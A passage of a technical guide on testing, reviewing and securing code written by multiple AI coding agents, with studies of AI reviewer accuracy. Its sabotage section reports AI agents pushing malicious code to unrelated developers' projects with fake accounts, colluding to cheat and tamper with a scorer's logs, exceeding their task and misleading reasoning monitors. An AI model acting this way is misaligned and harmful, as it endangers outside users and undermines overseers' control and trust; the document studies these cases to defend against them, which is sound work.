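On 26 tasks, at least three of the seven systems produced code with the same type of weakness. All seven used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so adding agents did not provide independent judgement. The systems also had the same tasks and similar prompts, which may have contributed to the shared weaknesses.

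The 170 cases make up 16.5% of the results, but that rate is a poor estimate for current projects. GPT-4o-mini is much weaker than current models, and Bai and colleagues chose the tasks for their security problems. They also reviewed only results that had triggered a warning, so they may have missed other weaknesses.

### Which tests reveal which failures

A contract test checks one module against the written interface, and an end-to-end test runs an operation through the whole program. A differential test gives the same input to two programs and compares the results. A property-based test generates many inputs and checks a rule that should hold for all of them. A mutation test checks the other tests by inserting a small fault into the program and seeing whether any of them fails.

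| Test | Example in the shop | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The parser must return 1999 for "$19.99", and the invoice module must print $19.99 for 1999 | A module that does not follow the contract | Anything the contract leaves out or gets wrong |
| End-to-end | The order for three mugs must produce a total of $65.29 | Mismatched units, names or data along the tested route | Faults on other routes, such as refunds, and attacks that nobody tries |
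| Differential | The old and new shops must produce the same invoices for last year's orders | Wrong results that nobody thought to calculate | Mistakes that both programs share, and features that only one has |
| Property-based | For any order, the subtotal must equal the quantity times the price the customer wrote | Unusual inputs that break the rule | Faults that leave the rule intact |
| Mutation | After the parser switches from cents to dollars, at least one test must fail | Interfaces that no test checks | Wrong expected results and missing features |

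Whether a test catches an error depends on the property it checks. The rule that the total must equal the subtotal plus tax holds even when every amount is 100 times too high. The rule in the table would catch that error.

A differential test is particularly useful for details such as the one-cent differences from tax rounding, but it misses an error if both shops use the same wrong method.

Mutation tests can show how much a test suite misses. In Charoosaei and colleagues' experiment, the existing tests caught 59% of the usable inserted faults in SciPy and 54% in Qiskit, but only 16% in pandas. Some of the missed faults may not change what the program does. Most ordinary mutations alter a single operator or value inside a module, so to test the assembled program, an agent should also change the interfaces between modules, for example by switching a unit, swapping two arguments or leaving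 out a field.

A high mutation score does not prove that the expected results are correct. The invoice agent's original test would catch many inserted faults in the invoice module, even though the test uses the wrong unit.

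## Reviewing the changes

A test covers only the cases its author thought of. A reviewer can notice a mistake that nobody thought to test, but only if they can see the relevant code.

### What a reviewer sees

Most reviews start from a diff, which lists the lines a pull request adds and removes, with a few unchanged lines around them. Suppose an agent changes `unit_price` to include tax, the same change that taxed the shop's customers twice, but this time the checkout page is already in the repository. The diff shows a correct calculation and passing tests, but not the checkout page, because the agent didn't change that file.

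The diff also doesn't show other open branches. If another agent is writing a refund page that calls `unit_price`, the call will look sensible to that page's reviewer, because the change to the function's meaning is still in another pull request.

Reviewers often lack the original request too. They usually have the agent's own description of the change, but an agent that misread the request will write a description that matches its code, so comparing the two won't reveal the mistake.

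Reviewers can open the rest of the repository, but like the agents that write the code, they need a reason to look.

### What human inspectors found

Michael Fagan introduced formal code inspection at IBM in 1976. A moderator led a small team that included the program's designer, its coder and a tester, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026). *Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) reports that design and code inspections found 82% of the defects in Fagan's original data. That figure leaves out defects that nobody ever found, so the true share may have been lower.

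Later results were usually lower. Across the studies in *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016), inspections found 34% of defects on average, with a median of 30% and a range from 8.5% to 92.7%. The number of readers may explain part of that range. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), which draws on data from commercial code inspections, estimates that a person working alone would catch 20% to 40% of errors.

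The same paper recommends reading about 100 lines an hour, for no more than about an hour at a time. At that pace, one person would need 10,000 hours, or about five working years, to read the million-line browser that Cursor's agents wrote in about a week.

Most companies now use a lighter process, in which one or two colleagues read a diff and comment on it. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should replace human inspectors, cites two studies of this practice. Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers' comments were mostly about style, small improvements and the purpose of the code, although finding defects was a main reason for the reviews. Czerwonka and colleagues concluded that reviews at Microsoft seldom caught deep logic errors and were more valuable for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable.

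Review may be even weaker at interfaces. In 1992, AT&T's programmers thought that enforced inspection guidelines and static analysis would have prevented some of their faults, but only a third of those were interface faults.

### How people review agents' pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had submitted to popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% had reviews only from other agents. People had visibly taken part in the remaining 16%.

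These figures suggest that people neglect agents' work, but a comparison within the same projects gives a different picture:

| Measure | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| A person visibly took part in the review | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Only people reviewed it (share of reviewed pull requests) | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Human comments that gave an agent an instruction | 25.9% | 1.6% |

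People took part about equally often, but a quarter of their comments on agents' work were instructions, such as telling an agent to fix a formatting error. The other comments included bare approvals, because Duma and colleagues counted "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review. A maintainer can also read a change without leaving a trace, so the figures don't show how much code people read.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a mid-sized software company's internal records to study what happens when output grows faster than the number of reviewers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It estimates the effect of AI by comparing each developer's output before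 and after they adopted the tools, using colleagues whose AI use had not changed to account for company-wide trends.

The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviews rose from 19% to 84%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without a comment doubled.

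The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weak evidence about hidden failures, though, because developers undo a change only after someone notices that it is wrong. The company is also unusual in giving its developers unlimited AI tools, so other companies may see a smaller increase in output and less strain on their reviewers.

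### How many defects AI reviewers find

If AI reviewers are to replace human ones, the people in charge need to know what AI reviewers miss. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested them on bugs that users had reported in open-source Python software. It traced each bug back to the pull request that introduced it, which produced 584 cases, and ran the reviewers on the 174 that came from a set people had already checked. A reviewer succeeded if at least one of its comments identified the known bug.

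They tried four language models, each with a single pass over the changes and with repeated criticism of its own review. The best two, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 with self-criticism, found 33.7% and 33.0% of the bugs. The commercial tool Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although 78.0% of its comments were useful, because sound suggestions about style or speed also count as useful. A team that judged the tool by whether its comments made sense would greatly overestimate how many bugs it catches.

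These percentages could be too low as a general estimate. The projects had merged all these pull requests, so the test leaves out bugs that human reviewers caught, and the detection rate doesn't count other bugs that the tested reviewers found. The percentages could also be too high for interface faults, because Pereira and colleagues used a model to discard bugs that a reviewer could not infer from the change itself, and 83% of the remaining bugs were errors in a program's logic.

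Newer models with more information also let many faults through. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as reviewers of 90 patches (small sets of changes) that agents had written for Django. All the patches had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests and a check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Each model worked at three levels of effort and had the original issue, the whole repository and the ability to run code.

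Opus at high effort accepted 45% of the wrong patches, and Haiku at low effort accepted 78%. The reviewers rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct patches. If one in six incoming patches were wrong and a project merged everything, 83% of its merged patches would be correct. Merging only the patches that Opus at high effort accepted would raise that to 91%.

Of 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect that made it wrong. The reviewers may have decided that the defect did not matter, and they may sometimes have been right. A model that later examined the 55 patches judged that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour in only 6 cases and did not require it in 32. Opus at high effort accepted 1 of those 6 patches and 17 of those 32.

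Reviewers did far better on small, standalone programs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment with six models and 1,036 short Python and Java programs, most of them single functions. The reviewers accepted 1.0% of the faulty programs when they gave just a verdict, and 0.8% when they also had to explain the fault and propose a repair. Other models judged that the explanations identified the actual defect 99.5% of the time, so the reviewers were not simply rejecting everything.

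AI reviewers rejected 10.6% of the supposedly correct programs when asked for only a verdict, and 16.0% when asked for an explanation and repair as well. But many of those programs turned out to be faulty, and after Farrag corrected the labels, the rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%. Further checks revealed a new defect in 39 cases, and in 29 of them a reviewer had already named it. So when an AI reviewer rejects code that passes its tests, the code may well be faulty.

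| Study | Code under review | Information | Faults missed or accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues | Pull requests with a bug that users later reported | The changes | About 67% with the best models |
| Shen and colleagues | Patches that passed the usual tests | The issue, repository and tools to run code | 45% to 78% |
| Farrag | Short programs, most with a known fault | The full requirement and program | About 1% |

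### Does missing context explain the gap?

The obvious explanation is that the reviewer of a short program can see all of it alongside its requirement, while the reviewer of a pull request sees only a fragment. If so, giving reviewers the missing information should help a lot.

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea. Three coding agents each attempted 113 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed all 339 results. The reviewer could always read the changes and the repository. In some conditions it also had the user's request and a record of how the agent had worked, including its messages, commands and failed tests. The researchers counted how many of 882 known problems the reviews mentioned. A separate run of GPT-5.6 Sol had listed those problems by comparing each result with a reference solution that the reviewer never saw.

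| What the reviewer had | All known problems found | Problems that made the task fail |
|---|---|---|
| Changes and repository | 23.0% | 22.9% |
| The same, with the request and the agent's messages | 29.0% | 30.8% |
| The same, with the full record turned into a list of questions to check | 30.4% | 40.4% |

The extra information helped, most clearly with the serious problems, although there were only 51 of those. But even the best method missed about 70% of all the problems and 60% of the serious ones. Some of the listed problems may have been differences from the reference solution that a reasonable reviewer would accept. The experiment always supplied the request and the record together, so it can't show how much the request alone contributed.

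Making the full record available raised the overall share only to 25.9%, and the reviewers opened about 10% of the record's text. Adding context can also make reviews worse. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), eight models reviewed 350 pull requests, and none found more than 31% of the issues that people had raised. The models did worse with structured information about the surrounding code than with the diff alone. *AACR-Bench* (2026) describes a likely reason: when a search retrieves the wrong files, the reviewer reliably catches only what the diff already shows, such as spelling and style errors.

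Missing context explains part of the gap, but probably not most of it. Shen and colleagues gave their reviewers the issue and the entire repository, and the best reviewer still accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

The choice of defects probably matters at least as much. Most of Farrag's faulty programs failed ordinary tests. For example, one greatest-common-divisor function kept calling itself with the same numbers. The Django patches were in the sample because they had passed such tests, and the bugs in CR-Bench-v2 had got past a project's own safeguards. Unclear requirements matter too. Where the issue clearly required the tested behaviour, Opus at high effort rejected five of six wrong patches, though six is far too few for a reliable rate.

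To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give reviewers the same defects both in a small program with a complete requirement and in a large project. None of these studies made that comparison.

### What a second reviewer adds

A project can also add reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each find a third of the defects. If their misses are independent, both miss a given defect with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so together they find 5/9 of the defects, or about 56%. If they miss the same defects, the second reviewer adds nothing and the total stays at a third.

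Real reviewers are probably somewhere between these extremes. Suppose half of the defects are impossible to see from the diff, and each reviewer independently finds two thirds of the rest. Each still finds a third overall, but two find only 44%, and no number of reviewers can find more than half:

| Relationship between the reviewers' misses | One reviewer | Two | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 33% | 56% | 98% |
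| Half the defects are invisible to everyone | 33% | 44% | 50% |
| Identical | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured how much reviewers overlap in the errors they find, using 150 errors planted in 30 documents and programs that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. A fresh session of Claude found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Of these, 35 were the same, so together they found 85 (57%), compared with about 96 if their misses had been independent. Two sessions of Claude together found only 64 (43%).

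The mixed pair's advantage may come partly from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well. Only ten of the 30 items were code, and a program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors; no human checked the matches. The 57% is also the mixed pair's best result across the different pairings of sessions in Song's study. Its lowest was 45%, while two Claude sessions ranged from 30% to 43%.

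Other evidence points to shared blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed code with access to the changes and the repository. It found 16% to 17% of the known problems in its own code and 24% to 28% of those in code by two other models. However, its own code had fewer problems, and those may have been harder for any reviewer to find.

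Many projects use the same AI product to write and review code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 pull requests that were both written and reviewed by AI products. In 84% of them, at least one review came from the product that had written the code. A product can use different models for writing and reviewing, so the reviewer doesn't necessarily have all the writer's blind spots.

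A second model can also make things worse if it is allowed to rewrite the code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had one model solve 116 programming problems and another review each solution and return a final version, without running anything:

| Writer | Reviewer | Solutions correct before review | After review | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
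| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Review by a different model helped when that model was better at programming than the author and did harm when it was worse. The harm can be avoided if the reviewer reports a fault with an input that demonstrates it, and the author then fixes the fault and reruns the tests.

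Using a different model for the second review does not help catch defects that are not visible in the diff. Two models from different companies will both approve the same diff of `unit_price`, because neither sees the checkout page. For interface faults, it is probably better to have one reviewer start from the code that provides the interface and the other from the code that uses it.

### A review procedure for interfaces

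The following four-step procedure applies only when a pull request changes something that other parts of the program rely on. The studies support some of the steps, but nobody has tested the whole procedure.

**The reviewer reads both sides of each changed interface.** They first list every name, parameter, unit, return value and error that the pull request changes, including any whose meaning changes while the code's types stay the same. They then search the main branch and the open branches for everything that uses each one. For `unit_price`, the search finds the checkout page and the unfinished refund page. The search should also cover database columns and exported files, as when writing a contract. In the most successful method in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the reviewer also checked the code that called or used the changed parts.

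**The reviewer needs to compare both sides with the contract and the original request.** Reading only the two sides does not show which is right when they disagree, and both can be wrong even when they agree.

Missing values deserve particular attention. In one task that Luo and colleagues studied, an agent gave the web framework FastAPI an option that could be on, off or not set. If an inner part of a program left the option unset, it was supposed to inherit the outer part's setting. The agent's code turned "not set" into "off" when it combined the parts, so the outer setting had no effect. The agent's own 11 tests passed despite this error. A contract that listed all three states would have given the reviewer a reason to test the unset case.

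If the contract does not settle a question, the reviewer should report that as a finding. This would help with the patches Claude accepted after describing their defects. A reviewer that suspects the program will do the wrong thing should not have to decide alone whether it matters. The concern should stay open until whoever is responsible for the contract answers it.

**The reviewer can trace one value through the whole system**, choosing one that is easy to recognise and following it from where it enters the program to every place it leaves. Luo and colleagues give an example from cattrs, a Python library that converts data from one form to another. Programmers can register their own function for a particular conversion. An agent added a new way to convert data and said the new code would still use those functions. The reviewer registered a function that always returned 999, then ran the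 new conversion on the text "1". The result was 1, so the new code had bypassed the registered function. An ordinary test might have accepted that result, because 1 looks like a correct conversion of "1".

In the shop, the reviewer could order five items at $12.34 each, with 8.875% tax:

| Place | Correct value | Value found |
|---|---|---|
| Parser's output | 1234, quantity 5 | 1234, quantity 5 |
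| Database | 1234, quantity 5 | 1234, quantity 5 |
| Printed invoice | $61.70, tax $5.48, total $67.18 | $61.70, tax $5.48, total $67.18 |
| Subtotal in the file for the accounting program, which expects dollars | 61.70 | 6170 |

The invoice is right, so a test that checked only the invoice would pass. The fault is in the exported file, which neither the parser's author nor the invoice module's author had to think about. A quantity of five is more useful than one, because the unit price and the line total are the same for a single item. The reviewer should write down the intermediate and final values, because two errors can cancel out, as they did in TinyMonOS.

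**Someone responsible for the whole project should approve changes to contracts.** An agent may propose an interface change because its own module needs it, but may not have enough information to predict the effects on other modules. In a small project, the orchestrator can decide. Where several planners each own a part, the decision has to go to the root planner or a person, since two planners could otherwise approve incompatible versions. The repository can enforce this by keeping contracts in separate files and blocking merges that change them without the right approval.

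This person or agent should not also have to approve every other change. Cursor's integrator became a bottleneck that way, and at the company that doubled its output, overloaded reviewers started approving changes without comment. Whoever approves a contract change should therefore list the modules that use the interface and who checked each one. If the list for `unit_price` omits the checkout page, anyone who knows the shop can see that the review missed it.

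## Checking for deliberate sabotage

An agent could deliberately put a defect into the program, perhaps by spreading it over several changes that each look harmless. Several agents could also each contribute a part. Reviewers who check each change separately could easily miss such a defect, just as they could miss the accidental clash over the shop's price cache. The diffs would have looked the same if an agent had planned that clash.

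Even a suspicious defect is weak evidence of intent, because accidental defects are much more common than deliberate ones. Suppose one serious defect in 10,000 is deliberate, and a warning sign, such as a missing permission check, is 50 times as common among deliberate defects as among accidental ones. A defect with that sign still has only about a 0.5% chance of being deliberate. A defect's silence doesn't prove intent either, since accidental defects are often silent too, as in TinyMonOS. Better evidence has to come from what the agent did before and after it wrote the code.

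### Documented cases

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have documented an agent deliberately sabotaging a real project it was assigned to build. But agents have tried to put malicious code into other people's projects.

The clearest case happened in July 2026 at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated company network. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 noticed one of the machines contacting GitHub. The agent looked for a repository that it thought the machine downloaded software from, and submitted malicious code there. The repository belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the test.

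*Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that after the maintainer refused the code, the agent submitted a rewritten version, used a second account to argue for it, and was still pressing the maintainers when it reached its token limit. In its *Incident Report*, AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

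AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the task, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. These figures are poor estimates of how often agents do this in ordinary programming, because AISI had asked for an attack, allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules, but some agents acted outside the task even with correct instructions.

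In September, Anthropic published its assessment of four other incidents. In the worst, Mythos 5 uploaded three versions of a malicious package to PyPI, the public source of most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the agent used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Because the package was new, the agent was attacking its users rather than sabotaging an existing project.

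Models from more than one company have behaved this way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also used fake accounts and deceptive pull requests to try to plant malicious code in simulated projects (Gooding, 2026, *New AISI Report Details How GPT-6 Astra Turned CTF Challenges*).

### What can distinguish intent from error

In both Mythos 5 cases, the agent clearly meant the code to be malicious, but investigators disagreed about whether it knew the targets were real.

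In July, Anthropic described the PyPI incident and two others as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote.

It changed its view partly because of an experiment in which Anthropic restarted the PyPI session from various points and edited the evidence in front of the model. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh sessions of the same model, shown individual results from the incident without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Claude Opus 4.7 responded differently. In another incident, it had attacked a real company that it assumed was part of the exercise, and it went ahead much less often once Anthropic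 added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

A similar experiment could help explain a suspicious defect in a software project. In the shop example, someone could rerun the invoice agent from just before the faulty edit, tell it plainly that prices are in cents, and repeat this several times. If the agent now usually writes correct code, it probably lacked the information. If it keeps making the same error, missing information is an unlikely cause, though carelessness is still possible. An agent that recognises the experiment might also behave better than it did the first time.

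Asking the agent is less reliable. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also often gave invalid reasons for believing the targets were simulated. Tests of other companies' models gave similar results.

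Hand-offs may make the problem worse. AISI paused the model just before it submitted the malicious code and warned it of the risks, but the model went ahead. Deutscher quotes Anthropic's hypothesis that the model's compaction notes and earlier actions implied that someone had approved what it was doing. If so, the model treated a plan in its own notes as permission. Comparing the plan with the original request, as the hand-off checklist recommends, would also help with this.

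Finding the same fault in five modules may only mean that five agents running the same model misunderstood the same sentence. It is stronger evidence of sabotage if an agent restores a defect after someone has explained the problem, as Mythos 5 did with its rejected code. Even then, reviewers should first check whether a faulty test is forcing the agent to restore the defect.

Actions outside the task are usually the strongest evidence of sabotage. The agent in AISI's test created false identities, and when someone publicly challenged its pull request, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent repairing an invoice module has no innocent reason to do either. Editing another worker's file is much weaker evidence, since agents often do that to get their own code working.

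### The xz Utils backdoor

In 2024, a human attacker came close to sabotaging xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. The attacker, using the name Jia Tan, sent the project a first patch in October 2021, did useful work for more than two years and gained the right to publish releases. During that time, other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed the maintainer to share control. Many people suspect that the attacker ran those accounts too.

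Two releases of xz, in late February and on 9 March 2024, contained a backdoor that could compromise SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines. Andres Freund found it after noticing that SSH logins used too much processor time and that Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, reported problems. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he writes that he suspected the package made by Debian, a version of Linux, before he traced the fault to xz itself. Freund develops the database PostgreSQL and is not a security analyst, as Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* points out. He announced the discovery on 29 March, about five weeks after the first bad release.

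Several ordinary practices had failed. Reviewers who read the repository could not have found the whole backdoor, because part of it was only in the archives that users downloaded. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) notes that the repository showed nothing amiss. Signatures on the releases didn't help. Liguori (2024), replying to Freund, inferred that the attacker had the project's signing key and could have altered older archives too. The Valgrind errors were a warning, but the contributor responded with supposed fixes.

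Freund judged intent from the contributor's conduct as well as the code. In a passage that Delalande (2024) quotes in another reply, he considered whether somebody had broken into the contributor's computer. He thought this less likely because the contributor had been active for several weeks and had discussed the "fixes" on various mailing lists.

An agent's session is much shorter than two and a half years, so the agent can't build trust in the same way. But a project's maintainers may come to trust a model or coding product after months of good work, and every new session then benefits from that reputation.

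### Agents acting together

A defect spread across several agents' work could arise only if the agents planned it together or their separate pieces happened to combine badly. Agents have made common plans even when running in separate sandboxes, which are meant to isolate them.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

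The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, within four hours the agents had a method of cheating that worked on every task. They then spent days working together to get the automatic scorer to accept the results, including by trying to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports more than 70,000 messages in total and says that 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents' main aim appears to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

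About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained falsified material. The agents mostly seemed to be trying to influence the scorer rather than deceive people, but a log that an agent can edit is weak evidence whatever the motive. The investigators also relied on AI to read the transcripts. One agent used stolen credentials to open a malicious draft pull request, with a harmless-sounding description, in a private Hugging Face repository. The AI that summarised this episode did not make clear that the pull request was malicious.

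Some agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to deceive people. The investigators could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Their findings therefore show that separate agents can cooperate to break the rules, but not how often this happens in other kinds of work. In a smaller example from AISI's own test, an agent left messages and account details on GitHub that later agents found and used.

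### Results of sabotage tests

Direct tests have been more reassuring. AISI used Claude Code to give four Claude models AI safety research tasks that they had an opportunity to undermine. None did so unprompted, according to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*. The models included an early version of Mythos, but not Mythos 5.

Models do much worse in tests that tempt them to harm outsiders to finish a task. Anthropic built a hacking challenge with no solution inside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

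These findings are compatible, because the models in the second kind of test were trying to complete the assignment. AISI likewise attributes the deception in its incident to persistent pursuit of the task. In a software project, then, an agent that does harm to meet its target is a more realistic concern than one that wants the project to fail. The stubs in the Bun project were a mild example of the first kind.

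Passing a test before release is limited evidence that a model will behave well, since Anthropic's tests had not revealed how badly Mythos 5 could behave. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) treated sabotage as a separate threat and argued that the company's models had no dangerous, coherent goals of their own. When Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

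### Is intent worth checking for?

Errors are certainly more common than sabotage. Agents misunderstand interfaces, lose constraints and break each other's code every day, while no one has documented an agent deliberately sabotaging a project it was assigned. Looking for a saboteur also takes time that could be spent on end-to-end tests.

Accidental defects occur wherever agents make mistakes, including places where tests easily find them. A saboteur would choose a function that the checks don't cover and where a fault would do the most damage. Detection rates for accidental defects would therefore be far too optimistic for sabotage.

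Suppose a project starts with 200 accidental defects and its checks remove 90%, leaving 20. Suppose it also has a 1% chance of containing one deliberate defect, which the checks have a 90% chance of missing. The expected number of surviving deliberate defects is 0.009, so there are about 2,200 times as many accidental ones. The two risks are equal only if a deliberate defect does about 2,200 times as much damage as the average surviving accidental defect. That ratio is plausible if the average accidental defect misaligns a column on an invoice and the deliberate one sends every customer's card details to a stranger. It is much less plausible in a program where ordinary mistakes can also expose card details.

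Nobody has measured the 1%, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. The sensible compromise is to spend most of the effort on errors and add protection against sabotage around the few functions where one defect could be disastrous. In the shop, those are payments, refunds, logins, permissions, and the scripts that build and release the program.

### Defensive practices

| Practice | What it covers | What it leaves open |
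|---|---|---|
| Recorded authorship | Finding everything else that the same session or account changed | An author with a good record, or a stolen account or key |
| Reproducible builds | A released program that differs from the reviewed source code | A defect in the source code itself |
| Least access | Actions outside the task, such as changing tests or publishing a release | A defect in the files the agent is supposed to edit |
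| Outside review of the combined change | Changes that are harmless separately and harmful together | Anything the reviewer overlooks or cannot see |
| Independent tests of critical functions | Wrong behaviour, whatever its cause | Behaviour that the tests never trigger |

**Authorship records** have to be more specific for agents than for people, since one model may have written the entire program. Each commit's record should identify the session, model version, instructions and approver. The system that runs the agents should store the record where they can't edit it. After the xz backdoor was discovered, Delalande asked for extra scrutiny of Linux kernel patches that involved the person who planted it. This was possible only because the project had recorded who took part.

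**A reproducible build** produces a byte-for-byte identical file whenever anyone builds the same source code with the same tools. Two people on separate machines can each build the program and compare the results with the released version. They have to start from the reviewed commit, because building from xz's release archives would have reproduced the backdoor. Somebody also has to make the comparison. In 2021, a user noticed that the checksum of a script from the testing company Codecov, a short code calculated from the file, did not match the published one, and so discovered that the script had been altered.

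**Least access** means giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. The invoice agent needs its own files and a way to run tests, but no payment credentials, release keys or unrestricted internet access. After the incident, AISI tightened its internet controls and began monitoring evaluations as they run (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, AISI, 2026). The original alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. Monitors should also judge actions separately from an agent's explanations. Anthropic found that a monitor reading Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated.

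**The outside reviewer** should read all changes to a critical function since the last release as one diff, along with the settings and scripts that affect it. This reviewer should have had no part in planning or writing the changes. A person is preferable for the most critical functions, since AI reviewers can share the writer's blind spots. AISI's attacker failed at this stage, when it met a maintainer with no stake in its task.

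Someone who has seen only the contract should write the **independent tests**, and agents should not be able to edit them. For refunds, these tests would check that the right customer receives the right amount once, and that nobody without permission can start a refund. They would catch accidental faults just as well, so they are worth writing even if no agent attempts sabotage.

The person in charge can also give agents less reason to cheat by making sure that the task is possible and that they may stop and report failure. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and found no way to do so.

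## Estimating how many defects remain

After the tests and reviews, the person in charge still has to decide whether the program is good enough to release. That depends on how many defects remain, and nobody can count undiscovered defects. A passing test suite and accepted pull requests are poor evidence of the number, though people often rely on them.

### Passing tests and accepted pull requests

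Agents usually keep working until the tests pass, so a passing suite mainly marks where they stopped. Suppose a suite catches 59% of faults, as SciPy's tests did when Charoosaei and colleagues inserted faults into the library. After an agent fixed the faults the suite caught, a program that started with 10 would have about 4 left and one that started with 1,000 would have about 410, but both would show the same passing result.

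Acceptance by a reviewer is also weak evidence. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 pull requests that agents had submitted to popular GitHub projects. Of the 364 that people merged, 79.1% had no visible round of feedback and revision. Among the merged pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 165 of 167 had none. The record doesn't show whether anyone checked the code that depended on these changes.

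A project can't work out an agent's error rate from its acceptance rate, because a rejected pull request doesn't always mean the agent made an error. Of 353 rejected pull requests, 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason.

*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used static analysis to look for new problems in 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents. Most of the problems concerned the structure of the code. Bugs were less common but often severe. Some agents seemed to introduce more problems than others, but the differences largely disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how much code each agent had changed. A project that compares its own agents should make the same adjustment.

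### Merged code by agents and by people

Following the code after the merge is more informative. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people from the same Python projects and periods. They searched for later commits that mentioned a bug fix, then used a tool to trace the corrected lines back to the commit that had introduced them. In all four periods, slightly fewer of the agents' pull requests contained a commit that the tool identified as the source of a bug. The differences were negligible in size, and only the one in the last period was statistically significant.

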